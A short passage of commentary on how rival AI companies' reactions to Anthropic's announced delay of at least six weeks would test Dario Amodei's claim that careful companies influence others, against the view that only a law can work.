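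Competitors' responses would also be informative. If Google and OpenAI announced similar delays after Anthropic's and let evaluators confirm them, that would support Amodei's claim that careful companies influence others. Using the six weeks to overtake Anthropic would instead support the view that only a law can work. Anthropic has said that the delay will last "at least" six weeks, so the result would be most informative if its security were still not good enough in January and a rival were about to release a better model.
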